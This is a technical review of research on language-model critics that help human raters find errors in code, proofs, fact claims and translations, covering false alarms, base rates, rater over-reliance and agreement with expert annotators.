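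Lan and colleagues had GPT-4 sort the comments into these categories, then trained a critic on pairs of critiques whose penalties differed by more than 5. Because they didn't fully trust GPT-4's sorting, they also had four small models revise the answers using each critique, and kept a pair only if the preferred critique led to better revisions on average. Reinforcement learning with this filter raised the average quality of the critiques from 5.71 to 6.07 out of 10, but without the filter quality fell to 4.84. The drop suggests that GPT-4's sorting contained many mistakes, although GPT-4 also gave these quality ratings.

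Models often explain real errors wrongly, though it is hard to tell how often. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested five models on programs with known bugs. When a model correctly rejected a program, GPT-4o compared the model's explanation with the known bug. Claude Sonnet 4.5 described the consequences of the bug correctly in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the set of programs, but its description matched the type of bug in only 58% to 75%.

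The figures for bug type may be too harsh. In an example from the paper, a loop should count digits until a number reaches 0 but stops at 12. The explanation points to the faulty condition and gives the right one, so a programmer could have fixed the bug from it. It still counts as a mismatch because it describes the bug as missing logic instead of a wrong value.

### Longer critiques find more and invent more

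McAleese and colleagues found that models invented bugs and nitpicked much more often than people did. CriticGPT did so less often than ChatGPT, and contractors who used CriticGPT did so less often than CriticGPT alone but more often than unaided contractors. The researchers still describe CriticGPT's rate as quite high.

Some of the gap between people and models probably comes from length, since unaided contractors made fewer comments. Raters marked whether a critique contained at least one fake problem. If each comment independently had a 20% chance of being false, a critique with two comments would contain at least one false comment 36% of the time, and a critique with four comments 59%. The longer critique would score worse even though its precision was the same.

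Among the models that McAleese and colleagues tested, those that invented bugs more often were also more likely to catch real ones, so a low rate of invented bugs is not enough to make a good critic. Critique length helps explain this pattern.

### Force Sampling Beam Search

CriticGPT uses a search procedure, Force Sampling Beam Search, to control this trade-off when it writes a critique. It relies on the format of the critiques, in which each comment follows a highlighted quotation from the answer:

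1. The program adds the marker that opens a quotation, which forces the critic to select part of the answer and comment on it. The critic writes 4 continuations.
2. The reward model scores the 4 critiques, and the program keeps the best 2.
3. The program removes the end of each surviving critique if its last paragraph contains no quotation. It then adds the marker again, forcing another comment, and the critic writes 4 continuations of each.
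4. The program again keeps the best 2 and repeats the process until there have been 4 rounds in total.
5. From all the critiques written in any round, the program chooses the one with the highest value of reward score + b × number of highlights, where b is a bonus set by the developer.

The opening round produces 4 critiques and each of the other three produces 8, so the program chooses among 28.

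The reward model learned from contractors whose instructions were to favor accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques without nitpicks. A doubtful extra comment therefore tends to lower the reward score, and the bonus determines how large a drop the developer will accept for one more comment. Suppose three of the candidates have these scores:

| Candidate | Reward score | Total with b = 0 | Total with b = 0.3 | Total with b = 0.8 |
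|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 highlights | 2.0 | **2.0** | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| 4 highlights | 1.6 | 1.6 | **2.8** | 4.8 |
| 5 highlights | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | **5.0** |

Without a bonus, the program chooses the shortest critique, which is likely to have the highest precision. With a large bonus, it chooses the longest, which is likely to have the highest recall. McAleese and colleagues tried four values of b, which gave CriticGPT averages of 2, 3, 4 and 5 highlights, and used the value that averaged 4 highlights as the standard setting. A developer can change b without retraining the critic.

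The search can only choose among comments that the critic produces, and it relies on the reward model to distinguish true comments from false ones. Applying the search to ChatGPT made its critiques more comprehensive, but they never reached high precision. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments had fewer false or trivial comments than the search did at any setting of b, for the same level of comprehensiveness.

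### The effect of base rates

Whether a rater should believe a critic also depends on how many of the outputs are flawed. Suppose a critic flags 80% of flawed outputs and 20% of sound ones. The second figure is its false alarm rate. If a share p of all outputs is flawed, the share of flagged outputs that are really flawed is:

0.8p / (0.8p + 0.2(1 − p))

The table applies this formula to 1,000 outputs.

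| Flawed outputs | Flawed and flagged | Sound but flagged | Flagged outputs that are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| 200 | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| 50 | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| 10 | 8 | 198 | 4% |

The critic's recall and false alarm rate are the same in every row, but a larger share of its warnings are false as the policy improves. When 5% of outputs are flawed, a rater who checks every flagged output will find nothing wrong in about five out of six. An automatic pipeline would penalize 190 sound outputs along with 40 flawed ones. The false alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to about 1% to bring the share of correct warnings back to 80%. In practice, recall may also drop as the policy improves, because a better policy's errors tend to be subtler.

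McAleese and colleagues used a version of CriticGPT, without the search, to review ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called "flawless". Most of these answers were not about code. When the critic reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, they judged that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly low rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

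The critic was useful, but about three quarters of its warnings did not lead to a substantially lower rating. Some of those warnings may have been true but minor, and contractors may have believed some false ones. Starting with the critiques that scored highest on the reward model made a review more likely to catch a real problem and reduced hallucinations. Reviewing only the answers with these critiques would miss some errors but waste less of the raters' time.

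The base rate of errors in published tests can differ greatly from the rate in actual use. *Hard2Verify* (2025) contains 200 model-written solutions to difficult mathematics problems, and human annotators marked 42% of the 1,860 steps as wrong. Only 4 of the 72 solutions by Claude Sonnet 4 were entirely correct. A critic that rejected all 72 would be right 94% of the time, but it would be useless for reviewing a policy that seldom makes mistakes.

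The false alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per step or per solution. Solutions in this set average about nine steps. If a critic wrongly flagged 5% of correct steps, independently at each step, it would flag at least one step in 37% of error-free nine-step solutions.

### Tests on sound proofs

A more direct way to measure false alarms is to give a critic outputs that contain no errors. Studies use conflicting names for these false alarms. When a critic rejects a correct program, Jin and Chen call it a false negative because they treat "correct" as the positive verdict, while other researchers call it a false positive.

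Kong and colleagues report figures for models available in July 2026, based on expert-labelled proofs. The last column of the table is calculated from their results and gives the share of rejections that would be right if only 5% of proofs were flawed and the other rates stayed the same.

| Model | Sound proofs rejected (%) | Flawed proofs rejected (%) | Rejections that would be right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
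| GPT-5.5 (highest reasoning setting) | 21.1 | 73.3 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.9 | 70.6 | 15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.1 | 65.0 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6.0 | 49.0 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6 | 37.9 | 36 |

GPT-5.5 comes close to the hypothetical critic, which catches 80% of flawed proofs and wrongly rejects 20% of correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8 has a much lower false alarm rate but misses more than 60% of flawed proofs. If the policy's proofs were usually correct, a rejection by Claude Opus 4.8 would be more than twice as likely to be right as one by GPT-5.5, but Claude Opus 4.8 would catch only about half as many flawed proofs.

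These rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues chose proofs on which another model's verdicts varied. The researchers also counted only rejections of whole proofs, so a critic that accepts a proof but adds a false minor complaint does not raise the rate.

Harder problems raise the rate of false alarms more for some models than for others. On a subset of 91 sound and flawed proofs for problems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams, GPT-5.5's score for judging sound proofs fell from 78.9 to 53.3, while Claude Opus 4.8's stayed above 90. GPT-5.5 was also the best of the tested models at writing proofs for these problems, so a critic that is good at solving a problem can still reject correct solutions to it.

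### Tests on correct programs

Jin and Chen used more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy one. They asked models whether each program met its description, without letting them run the code. One prompt asked only for a verdict, another also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and a fix if the model rejected the program. The table shows the percentage of correct programs that two of the models rejected. HumanEval and MBPP are two widely used sets of Python tasks.

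| Model and tasks | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HumanEval | 26.2 | 58.5 | 73.2 |
| GPT-4o, MBPP | 35.9 | 74.1 | 87.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval | 26.2 | 34.1 | 36.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, MBPP | 58.5 | 55.7 | 62.3 |

GPT-4o is an old model, but its results show how strongly a prompt can affect false alarms. On MBPP, asking for an explanation and a fix reduced the number of buggy programs it accepted from 19 to almost none, but raised the number of correct programs it rejected from 184 to 451. The prompts asked for the verdict first, so the explanation could not have affected it. The request alone seems to have biased the model toward reporting a fault. A critic always has to explain what is wrong, so tests that ask only for a verdict may underestimate its false alarms.

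The exact percentages are uncertain. With the same full prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 36.0% of the correct HumanEval programs in one experiment and 46.0% in another.

Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting a correct program. In almost half (48.2%), the critic claimed the logic was wrong, often without giving an input for which the program would fail. In another 14.1% it added a requirement that was not in the task, in 13.2% it reported a nonexistent error at a boundary, such as a loop ending one step too early, and in 11.7% it misread the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare. By contrast, GPT-5.5's false alarms on proofs came almost entirely from excessive strictness.

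Running the code can remove many of these false alarms. When a model rejected a program and proposed a fix, Jin and Chen ran both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. They accepted the original if both versions passed and behaved the same way, since the fix was unnecessary, or if the original passed and the fix failed, since the fix had added an error. Averaged over the five models, the false alarm rate fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP, though in most cases slightly more buggy programs were accepted. The check relied on the tests that define which programs count as correct, which a rater reviewing a new program usually doesn't have.

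Some smaller studies also find that false alarm rates differ widely between models and between the kinds of error they look for. In *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026), models looked for problems in 15 correct database queries. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 flagged 47% of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 33%, o1-preview 7% and o3-mini none. The differences were not statistically significant, and a model that flags none of 15 queries could still have an underlying false alarm rate of almost 20%. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) tested a model's reviews of software requirements, which are written statements of what a program must do. The model raised no false alarms about whether a requirement was correct or appropriate, but many about conformance, which in the usual engineering standard means following an approved template and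 style. A single false alarm rate for a critic can hide such differences between kinds of error.

### When an "error-free" output contains an error

All of these tests assume that the outputs labeled error-free contain no errors. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) describes a few cases in which manual inspection showed that a model was right to reject a program that had passed its tests. Jin and Chen warn that some of their task descriptions may be ambiguous, so a model could reasonably reject the reference program.

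A correct final answer is weak evidence that the work is sound. In *EngTrace* (2025), a set of engineering problems, an automatic check flagged arithmetic steps in solutions that reached the right answer. A domain expert read 189 of these flags and confirmed that 171 were real errors. A study that treated every solution with a correct answer as error-free would have counted all 189 flags as false alarms, although only 18 were.

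## Controlled experiments with raters: what happens when the critic is wrong

A hallucinated critique damages a rating only if the rater believes it. Riley and colleagues tested how often professional translators accept false marks. They took one document in each language pair and marked one or two random tokens in every segment as a major error, avoiding anything that three earlier annotators had marked. They mixed these false marks with one annotator's genuine ones, and the translators reviewed them without knowing where any of the marks came from.

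The translators deleted most of the false marks but kept 12.8% of them unchanged in Chinese-to-English translations and 24.8% in English-to-German ones. Riley and colleagues had expected them to keep almost none. The median translator kept 8.8% and 13.5%, respectively, so a few translators raised the averages, including one who kept 78.8%. A mark on random words is probably easier to reject than a hallucinated critique that gives a plausible reason.

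### Fact checking with and without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, varied how much of a critic's output raters could see. The task was to judge whether sentences were accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from real answers by Google's Gemini, and three trained fact-checkers had labelled each one. The critic was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains whether each claim holds and gives a verdict on the sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and used the most common verdict. They measured confidence in that verdict as the share of usable runs that agreed with it.

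The checker was right on 87.7% of sentences. The researchers recruited raters online without testing their skill at fact checking. Single raters were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 62% or lower, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the checker. Leaving these sentences to the raters and the rest to the checker raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

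Jain and colleagues then tried to help raters with the uncertain sentences. They compared ten groups, one without help and nine with different forms of it. Eight of the nine saw some selection from the following parts of the checker's output:

- search results, with links and short extracts
- evidence, meaning the quotations that the checker had selected
- reasoning about each claim
- the verdict
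- the confidence, as a word and a percentage

The ninth group saw a "debate" of two full outputs without confidence scores, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. The table shows the percentage of single ratings that were correct for three of the ten groups. The last figure is calculated from the others in its row and the checker's accuracy.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Checker right | Checker wrong |
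|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3 | 71.3 | 61.5 |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3 | 79.3 | 64.0 |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8 | 86 | about 45 |

The checker's reasoning and verdict helped raters a great deal when the checker was right and hurt them about as much when it was wrong. Quoted evidence helped less when the checker was right but did no harm when it was wrong, probably because the quotations can still be sound and useful even if the checker draws the wrong conclusion from them.

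Neither showing raters the checker's low confidence nor warning them that its output could be misleading prevented over-reliance. Raters who saw only the verdict and the confidence also over-relied on the checker. With the verdict alone, the drop was too small to distinguish from chance. The debate and the search results without selected evidence had no clear effect in either direction, and Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored them. The debate contained twice as much text as any other form of help.

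Paying raters for accuracy did not solve the problem either. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. Among raters offered the bonus, those who saw the checker's reasoning and verdict still did worse than unaided raters on items the checker got wrong.

The harm from a wrong verdict is better established than the overall benefit of evidence alone. Evidence alone was the only one of the nine forms of help that significantly improved accuracy (p = 0.023), but if none of the nine had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 19% chance of at least one p-value this low. Evidence alone was also not significantly better overall than evidence with reasoning and a verdict.

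Whether to show the verdict also depends on how often it is right. If the effects in the table applied to other sentences, raters would be right more often with the reasoning and verdict added than with evidence alone once the checker was right more than about 74% of the time. But the rater may be unnecessary when the checker is reliable. On the sentences where its confidence was above 62%, the checker was right about 92% of the time, while by the same calculation raters who saw its reasoning and verdict would be right only about 83% of the time.

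### Practice removed the benefit

In a later experiment, several raters judged each uncertain sentence with the help of evidence, and their majority vote was right 84.5% of the time. Combining these votes with the checker's verdicts on the other sentences gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, two points higher than with unaided raters. But the unaided ratings came from the first round of the study, while the later experiment was open to people who had already taken part and had more practice.

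A third round compared practised raters with and without help at the same time. Individual unaided raters were right on 74.1% of the uncertain sentences, up from 67.3% in the second round. When Jain and colleagues combined the raters' majority votes with the checker's verdicts, overall accuracy was 90.3% with unaided raters and 90.5% with raters who saw evidence. Raters who saw the checker's full output, including its confidence, were right on 70.0% of the uncertain sentences, significantly worse than unaided raters.

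Much of the two-point gain may therefore have come from practice, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge. The third round is probably the better guide to professional raters, who do similar tasks every day. It suggests they would gain little from this checker's evidence and could lose accuracy if they saw its conclusions.

### Raters who know that the system is usually right

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied people who judged the answers of a model that was correct on 75% of the questions. Participants knew only that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". The model defended an answer instead of criticizing one, but participants faced the same difficulty as a rater with a critic, since they had to spot occasional mistakes by a source that was usually right.

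In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. They guessed, discussed each question with GPT-3.5 and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but was still significantly below the 75% they would have achieved by always accepting the model's direct answer.

Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both options before the discussion. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they were more accurate than the others when the model's direct answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison, so the result needs to be replicated. It suggests that opposing arguments can make people less likely to accept a wrong answer, as the debate in the DeepMind study may have done.

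The second study gave people more time and better sources. In it, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they estimated how likely each option was to be correct, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of the freelancers also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Final accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it. Neither group did better than it would have by accepting every GPT-4 answer.

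Participants' research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong. This also happened to participants who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports existing beliefs. They suggest that participants became more confident in the whole answer whenever they confirmed any part of it.

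One of the Lojban questions shows how this can go wrong. Participants had to choose between two translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" that differed in a single word, `klaku` or `krixa`. GPT-4's list sensibly included looking up both words, but it also included checking whether the opening phrase meant "At the funeral, I". Both options began with that phrase, so confirming its meaning could not show which was better, and a participant who had been 75% sure of GPT-4's answer should have remained 75% sure. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggested research questions likely to help a non-expert.

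The study does not prove that seeing GPT-4's answer caused the misplaced confidence. Some questions may have had misleading search results, which could also have fooled people who never saw the answer. Ten people did the research without any AI help and also averaged 73%, but Recchia and colleagues did not assign them at random. Their scores varied far more than those of the 106 participants in the main study. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main study, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. GPT-4's answers may have lowered the scores of strong researchers and raised those of weak ones, but ten people are too few to establish this.

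Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed data from Bowman and colleagues (2022), who had found that people who talked with a model answered questions better than either the people or the model alone. The new analysis suggests that part of the gain came from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. This strategy works while people know things the model doesn't, but it doesn't require them to recognize the model's mistakes. A critic's success with knowledgeable raters could have the same explanation.

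Raters can also be biased before they read anything from the model. Recchia and colleagues warn that people who can guess what a capable model would answer may already lean toward that answer. With a critic, this kind of bias could lead raters to dismiss true comments if they trust the policy, or to accept false ones if they trust the critic.

### Whether a list of errors stops the search

In the experiment by McAleese and colleagues, contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments mostly kept or deleted them and less often added their own. They therefore served more to filter the critic's findings than to find bugs it had missed.

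These counts alone don't show that the comments discouraged searching, because contractors may have looked carefully and found nothing more. The code review experiment by Tufano and colleagues is a more direct test. Its reviewers rarely found inserted flaws that GPT-4's draft had missed, and the draft also affected where they commented.

The typical reviewer with a draft commented on about as many lines as one without, but reviewers with the same draft tended to comment on the same lines. For one Java program, three unaided reviewers reported eight issues in places that no one else in their group mentioned. Three reviewers who started from GPT-4's draft reported only three such issues.

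This overlap matters when a developer combines the work of several raters. If three unaided raters each had an independent 50% chance of finding a bug, at least one would find it 87.5% of the time. If all three relied on the same draft and it missed the bug, the second and third raters would add little.

Translators seem to keep searching for errors when they are given a machine's marks. In the experiment by Riley and colleagues, those who started from machine marks finished with roughly 2.5 times as many marks as the machine had made for Chinese to English, and 2.8 times as many for English to German. Both figures are close to the 2.7 times for unaided translators, so the machine's marks do not appear to have reduced the search much. In the study by Zouhar and colleagues, annotators still noticed blatant errors that GPT-4 had left unmarked. The study also looked for over-reliance that grows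 as people get used to good suggestions, and concluded that it had not developed.

Text length may explain why translators and programmers behaved differently. An annotator scoring an 18-word segment will probably read all of it, whatever the machine has marked, while a reviewer with a program of several hundred lines can go from comment to comment without reading the code in between. None of these experiments varied the length to test this.

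### When to show the critique

If a critique narrows raters' search for errors, they could review the answer before seeing the critique. Tufano and colleagues suggest this order, but it is untested. Jain and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues as evidence that requiring people to make an initial decision before they see AI advice can reduce over-reliance.

Asking raters for an initial guess may not be enough to protect them from a critic's errors. Participants in both studies by Recchia and colleagues gave their own estimate before they saw the model's output, and they still moved toward its wrong answers. But they had done no research when they gave these estimates, which in the first study were barely better than chance. A rater who has spent 50 minutes reviewing a program has much firmer grounds for disagreeing with a critic, though requiring a full review first would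 lose any time the critic might save.

Developers may not like reviewing code before they see a model's review. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar that tested two versions of a review tool. One showed a model's review at the start, and the other answered developers' questions on request. Developers generally preferred to start with the model's review, although this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Their preference doesn't show which version helped them find more errors.

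Another option is to show raters the critic's evidence without its conclusion. The DeepMind study tested this for factual claims and found that it avoided over-reliance, even when it no longer improved accuracy. For code, the closest equivalent might be to show an input and the program's output, and let the rater decide whether the output is wrong. These experiments did not test that version, and it would not help with flaws that don't affect the output, such as misleading documentation.

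A direct test of timing would randomly assign raters to see the same critiques before or after their own review. Some critiques would contain a known false comment, and others would omit a known error. The false comments would measure over-reliance, as in the translation experiment by Riley and colleagues, and the omitted errors would show whether raters still searched for errors themselves.

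## Comparisons with expert annotators: error spans in translations and other text

Researchers check whether a critic marks errors in the right places by comparing its error spans with those of expert annotators on the same texts. Ideally, at least two experts mark each text, because experts disagree with each other. Their level of agreement shows how much agreement to reasonably expect from the model. Most of this work is on translation, where professional translators have long marked errors under detailed guidelines.

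### Span F1 and agreement by chance

Suppose a translation reads "The committee will meet on Thursday in the town hall", but the source text gives the day as Tuesday. An expert marks "will meet on Thursday", which is 21 characters long. A model marks "Thursday" (8 characters) and, wrongly, "town hall" (9 characters). Span F1 is the F1 of the model's marks, with the expert's marks as the answer key. The result depends heavily on what counts as a match:

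| Rule for a match | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same boundaries | 0/2 | 0/1 | 0 |
| Count shared characters | 8/17 | 8/21 | 0.42 |
| Any overlap | 1/2 | 1/1 | 0.67 |

Using the model's annotations as the answer key instead of the expert's would swap precision and recall but leave F1 the same. Researchers can therefore also use F1 to compare two experts without treating either as the answer key.

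F1 does not correct for chance agreement, so two annotators who each mark most of a text will get a high F1 even if they mark at random. For scores and error counts, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which does correct for chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at the level of chance, and a negative value means systematic disagreement. By convention, a value below 0.667 is too low even for tentative conclusions.

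### Four models and 70 language pairs

In 2023, researchers began prompting general language models to mark translation errors. GEMBA-MQM used GPT-4 for this, and AutoMQM used Google's PaLM models. Both followed Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme in which annotators record the location, type and severity of each error. Prompted models were soon good at ranking whole translation systems, where mistakes about single sentences can cancel out.

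Marking the right words is much harder. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) cites results from the 2025 round of WMT, a yearly translation competition, where the best automatic systems reached a character-level F1 of 9% to 13%, compared with 47% for human annotators.

Their own study, published by Apple in October 2026, tests Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B on three sets of translations, most of them several paragraphs long:

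- WMT 2023 covers English to German and Chinese to English, with three independent rounds of MQM annotation.
- Apple's own collection of web texts covers 70 language pairs, with two rounds of MQM annotation by professionals.
- WMT 2025 covers 14 language pairs. Its annotators used the simpler error span annotation, which doesn't record types of error.

Apple has never released its collection, so the models can't have seen those annotations in training. The models quoted the text they were marking and gave its character positions, but for every model at least 80% of the positions pointed to different text. Almaghout and colleagues therefore located the marks by searching for the quoted words.

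The table shows F1 between human annotators, followed by F1 between Gemini 2.5 Flash and the humans.

| | WMT 2023 | 70 language pairs | WMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any overlap | 0.51 / 0.43 | 0.36 / 0.33 | 0.45 / 0.30 |
| Shared characters | 0.43 / 0.39 | 0.28 / 0.25 | 0.43 / 0.17 |
| Major errors | 0.45 / 0.43 | 0.20 / 0.24 | 0.32 / 0.22 |
| Minor errors | 0.33 / 0.17 | 0.27 / 0.19 | 0.23 / 0.15 |
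| Error-free segments | 0.10 / 0.12 | 0.18 / 0.15 | 0.47 / 0.37 |

Humans agreed with each other more than with Gemini on most measures, and the other three models mostly did no better than Gemini. But agreement between humans was also low, with F1 between two professionals never much above 0.5 even under the most generous rule.

On WMT 2023, the gap between Gemini and the humans was small for major errors and large for minor ones. Almaghout and colleagues point out that minor errors increasingly determine which translation system is better, because good systems make few major ones. The models also did badly on several less common types of error. For punctuation errors on WMT 2023, F1 was 0.28 between humans and at most 0.06 between any model and the humans.

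The models failed most strikingly on translations from English into Egyptian Arabic, about 60% of which were in Modern Standard Arabic instead. Human annotators were told to mark the whole of any such translation as an error and score it zero, and they did so consistently, with an alpha above 0.90. The models received the same instruction but gave these translations high scores because they were accurate, though in the wrong variety of Arabic. Alpha between models and humans was negative. A critic that checks a text phrase by phrase can miss an error that affects all of it.

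These results may understate what stronger models can do. Almaghout and colleagues used one prompt without examples, turned reasoning off for DeepSeek and Qwen, and set it to low for GPT-OSS.

### When a model agrees with experts more than they agree with each other

On the 70 language pairs, Gemini agreed with the humans slightly more than the humans agreed with each other about major errors (0.24 against 0.20) and mistranslations (0.30 against 0.29). Almaghout and colleagues then calculated an overall score for each translation from the marks and used alpha to measure agreement on the scores. Gemini's agreement with the humans was significantly higher than agreement between humans in 25 pairs and significantly lower in 7.

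This doesn't make Gemini a better annotator than the professionals. Of the 25 pairs, 20 were among the 32 that don't involve English, such as Japanese to Portuguese, where the professionals agreed with each other unusually poorly. The result also depends on the model and the task. DeepSeek's agreement was significantly higher in 3 pairs and lower in 55. On WMT 2025, which has 44 combinations of language pair and subject area, Gemini's agreement was higher in 8 and lower in 20. Its best results were on literary texts, where its agreement was higher in 4 of 12 language pairs and lower in 6.

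The method also slightly inflates the models' alpha on WMT 2023. To calculate a model's alpha, Almaghout and colleagues replaced one round of human annotation at a time with the model's. WMT 2023 has three rounds, so each group still included two humans, whose agreement with each other counted toward the model's result. Gemini matched the human level for Chinese to English on this measure.

Low human agreement can come from one careless round of annotation. For English to Hindi and English to Thai, alpha between the two human rounds was negative or close to zero, while Gemini's annotations agreed much more with one round than with the other. Almaghout and colleagues suggest using such differences to flag rounds that need investigation. The round that agrees more with the model is not necessarily the better one, because its annotators might share the model's biases or have consulted a language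 model themselves.

### Texts without errors

A critic also has to recognize when a translation has no errors. Neither humans nor models did this consistently on the two MQM test sets, where F1 for error-free segments was at most 0.18. The human F1 on WMT 2023 was 0.10, which is what two annotators would get if each called 20 translations error-free and they agreed on only two of them. Almaghout and colleagues explain that annotators often disagree about whether a slight imperfection in several paragraphs of nearly perfect translation counts as a minor error. Humans did better on WMT 2025, at 0.47, but DeepSeek scored 0.05 there and 0.00 on the other two sets.

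Models vary widely in how readily they mark errors. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had six models mark errors in 2,854 translations from WMT 2024 that professional translators had already marked. The table shows results for four of the models.

| Annotator | Marks per translation | Translations left unmarked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Professional translators | 0.7 | 66 |
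| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.8 | 50 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.4 | 31 |
| GPT-4o | 1.7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.3 | 2.3 | 6 |

The lower rows probably include many false alarms, but the translators may also have left small errors unmarked.

Almaghout and colleagues cite Kasner and colleagues as finding that humans consistently agree with each other about error spans more than models agree with humans. But Kasner and colleagues left translation out of this comparison because only a small fraction of the translations had two annotators and the results varied too much between languages.

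### A newer model and less-studied languages

The highest agreement for a single model comes from a study with a small sample, *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026). The study used questions from AI benchmarks, translated into nine European languages by the translation service DeepL. Professional linguists marked errors in 25 items per language. Two marks counted as a match if their overlap covered at least 80% of the shorter one.

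GPT-5.2 had an average F1 of 0.55 and an average recall of 0.44, which implies a precision of roughly 0.7. Most of its marks therefore matched a linguist's, but it missed more than half of the errors the linguists marked. The other models did far worse, with Mistral-Large scoring 0.23, GPT-4o-mini 0.15 and Llama 4 0.13. xCOMET-XXL, which was built specifically to detect translation errors, scored 0.28.

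Only one linguist worked on each language, so nobody knows whether a second linguist would have agreed with the first more than GPT-5.2 did. GPT-5.2's F1 ranged from 0.34 to 0.78 between languages, but with 25 items per language, some of that spread could reflect chance or the habits of a single linguist.

Some disagreement was about what counts as a translation error. One English question says "terrestrial plants" where it should say "terrestrial planets", and the German version repeats the mistake. An annotator who marks the German phrase has found a real problem, but the translator did not introduce it. About 8% of the linguists' marks fell on passages affected by faulty English, compared with 14% of Mistral-Large's and 6% of GPT-5.2's. Thellmann and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to identify the faulty English, which may have given it an advantage on this measure.

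For languages with little training data, the choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. In *SiniticMTError*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2025) had native speakers mark errors in 2,009 Mandarin and 1,402 Cantonese sentences translated from English, along with small trial sets in Wu Chinese and Hokkien. They then tested five models on the Mandarin and Cantonese sentences. In the table, precision is the share of characters marked by the model that native speakers also marked. The correlation compares quality scores calculated from the two sets of marks.

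| Model | Precision, Mandarin (%) | Precision, Cantonese (%) | Correlation, Mandarin | Correlation, Cantonese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.9 | 59.7 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o | 40.5 | 51.7 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-14B | 44.3 | 57.8 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

The models look better at Cantonese than Mandarin when measured by precision, but worse when measured by correlation. This is probably because the Cantonese translations were much poorer, with more than six marked errors per sentence compared with fewer than two in Mandarin. A mark placed almost anywhere in a Cantonese sentence has a good chance of touching an error. The correlation is harder to raise by luck, because the model has to tell worse sentences from better ones. Liu and colleagues don't report recall, so we can't tell from the study how many errors the models missed.

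### Errors that the experts missed

Agreement with experts measures accuracy only if the experts find nearly all the errors. Suppose a text contains 10 errors and an expert marks 5 of them and nothing else. The table shows how other annotators would score against that expert.

| Annotator's marks | F1 against the expert | Real errors found |
|---|---|---|
| The same 5 errors | 1.00 | 5 |
| All 10 errors | 0.67 | 10 |
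| All 10 errors and 5 false alarms | 0.50 | 10 |
| 5 errors chosen independently of the expert (on average) | 0.50 | 5 |

Suppose an expert marks only half of the errors in a translation, and critics are scored by F1 against the expert's spans. A perfect critic would score 0.67, well below a critic that misses the same errors as the expert. A critic that finds every error but raises some false alarms could score the same as a second expert who misses half of the errors. Using the expert's spans as rewards would train the policy to fix only the errors the expert noticed.

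Separating real errors from false alarms requires someone to judge the marks that only the model made. Kasner and colleagues did this on a small scale, using news articles containing propaganda and texts that describe structured data, such as a weather forecast written from a table of measurements. They judged a sample of 216 model marks without knowing which model had made each one, and rated 49.5% correct and a further 9.2% partly correct. The rest included misreadings of the data, such as a claim that wind measurements were missing when they were present, and real problems labelled with the wrong type.

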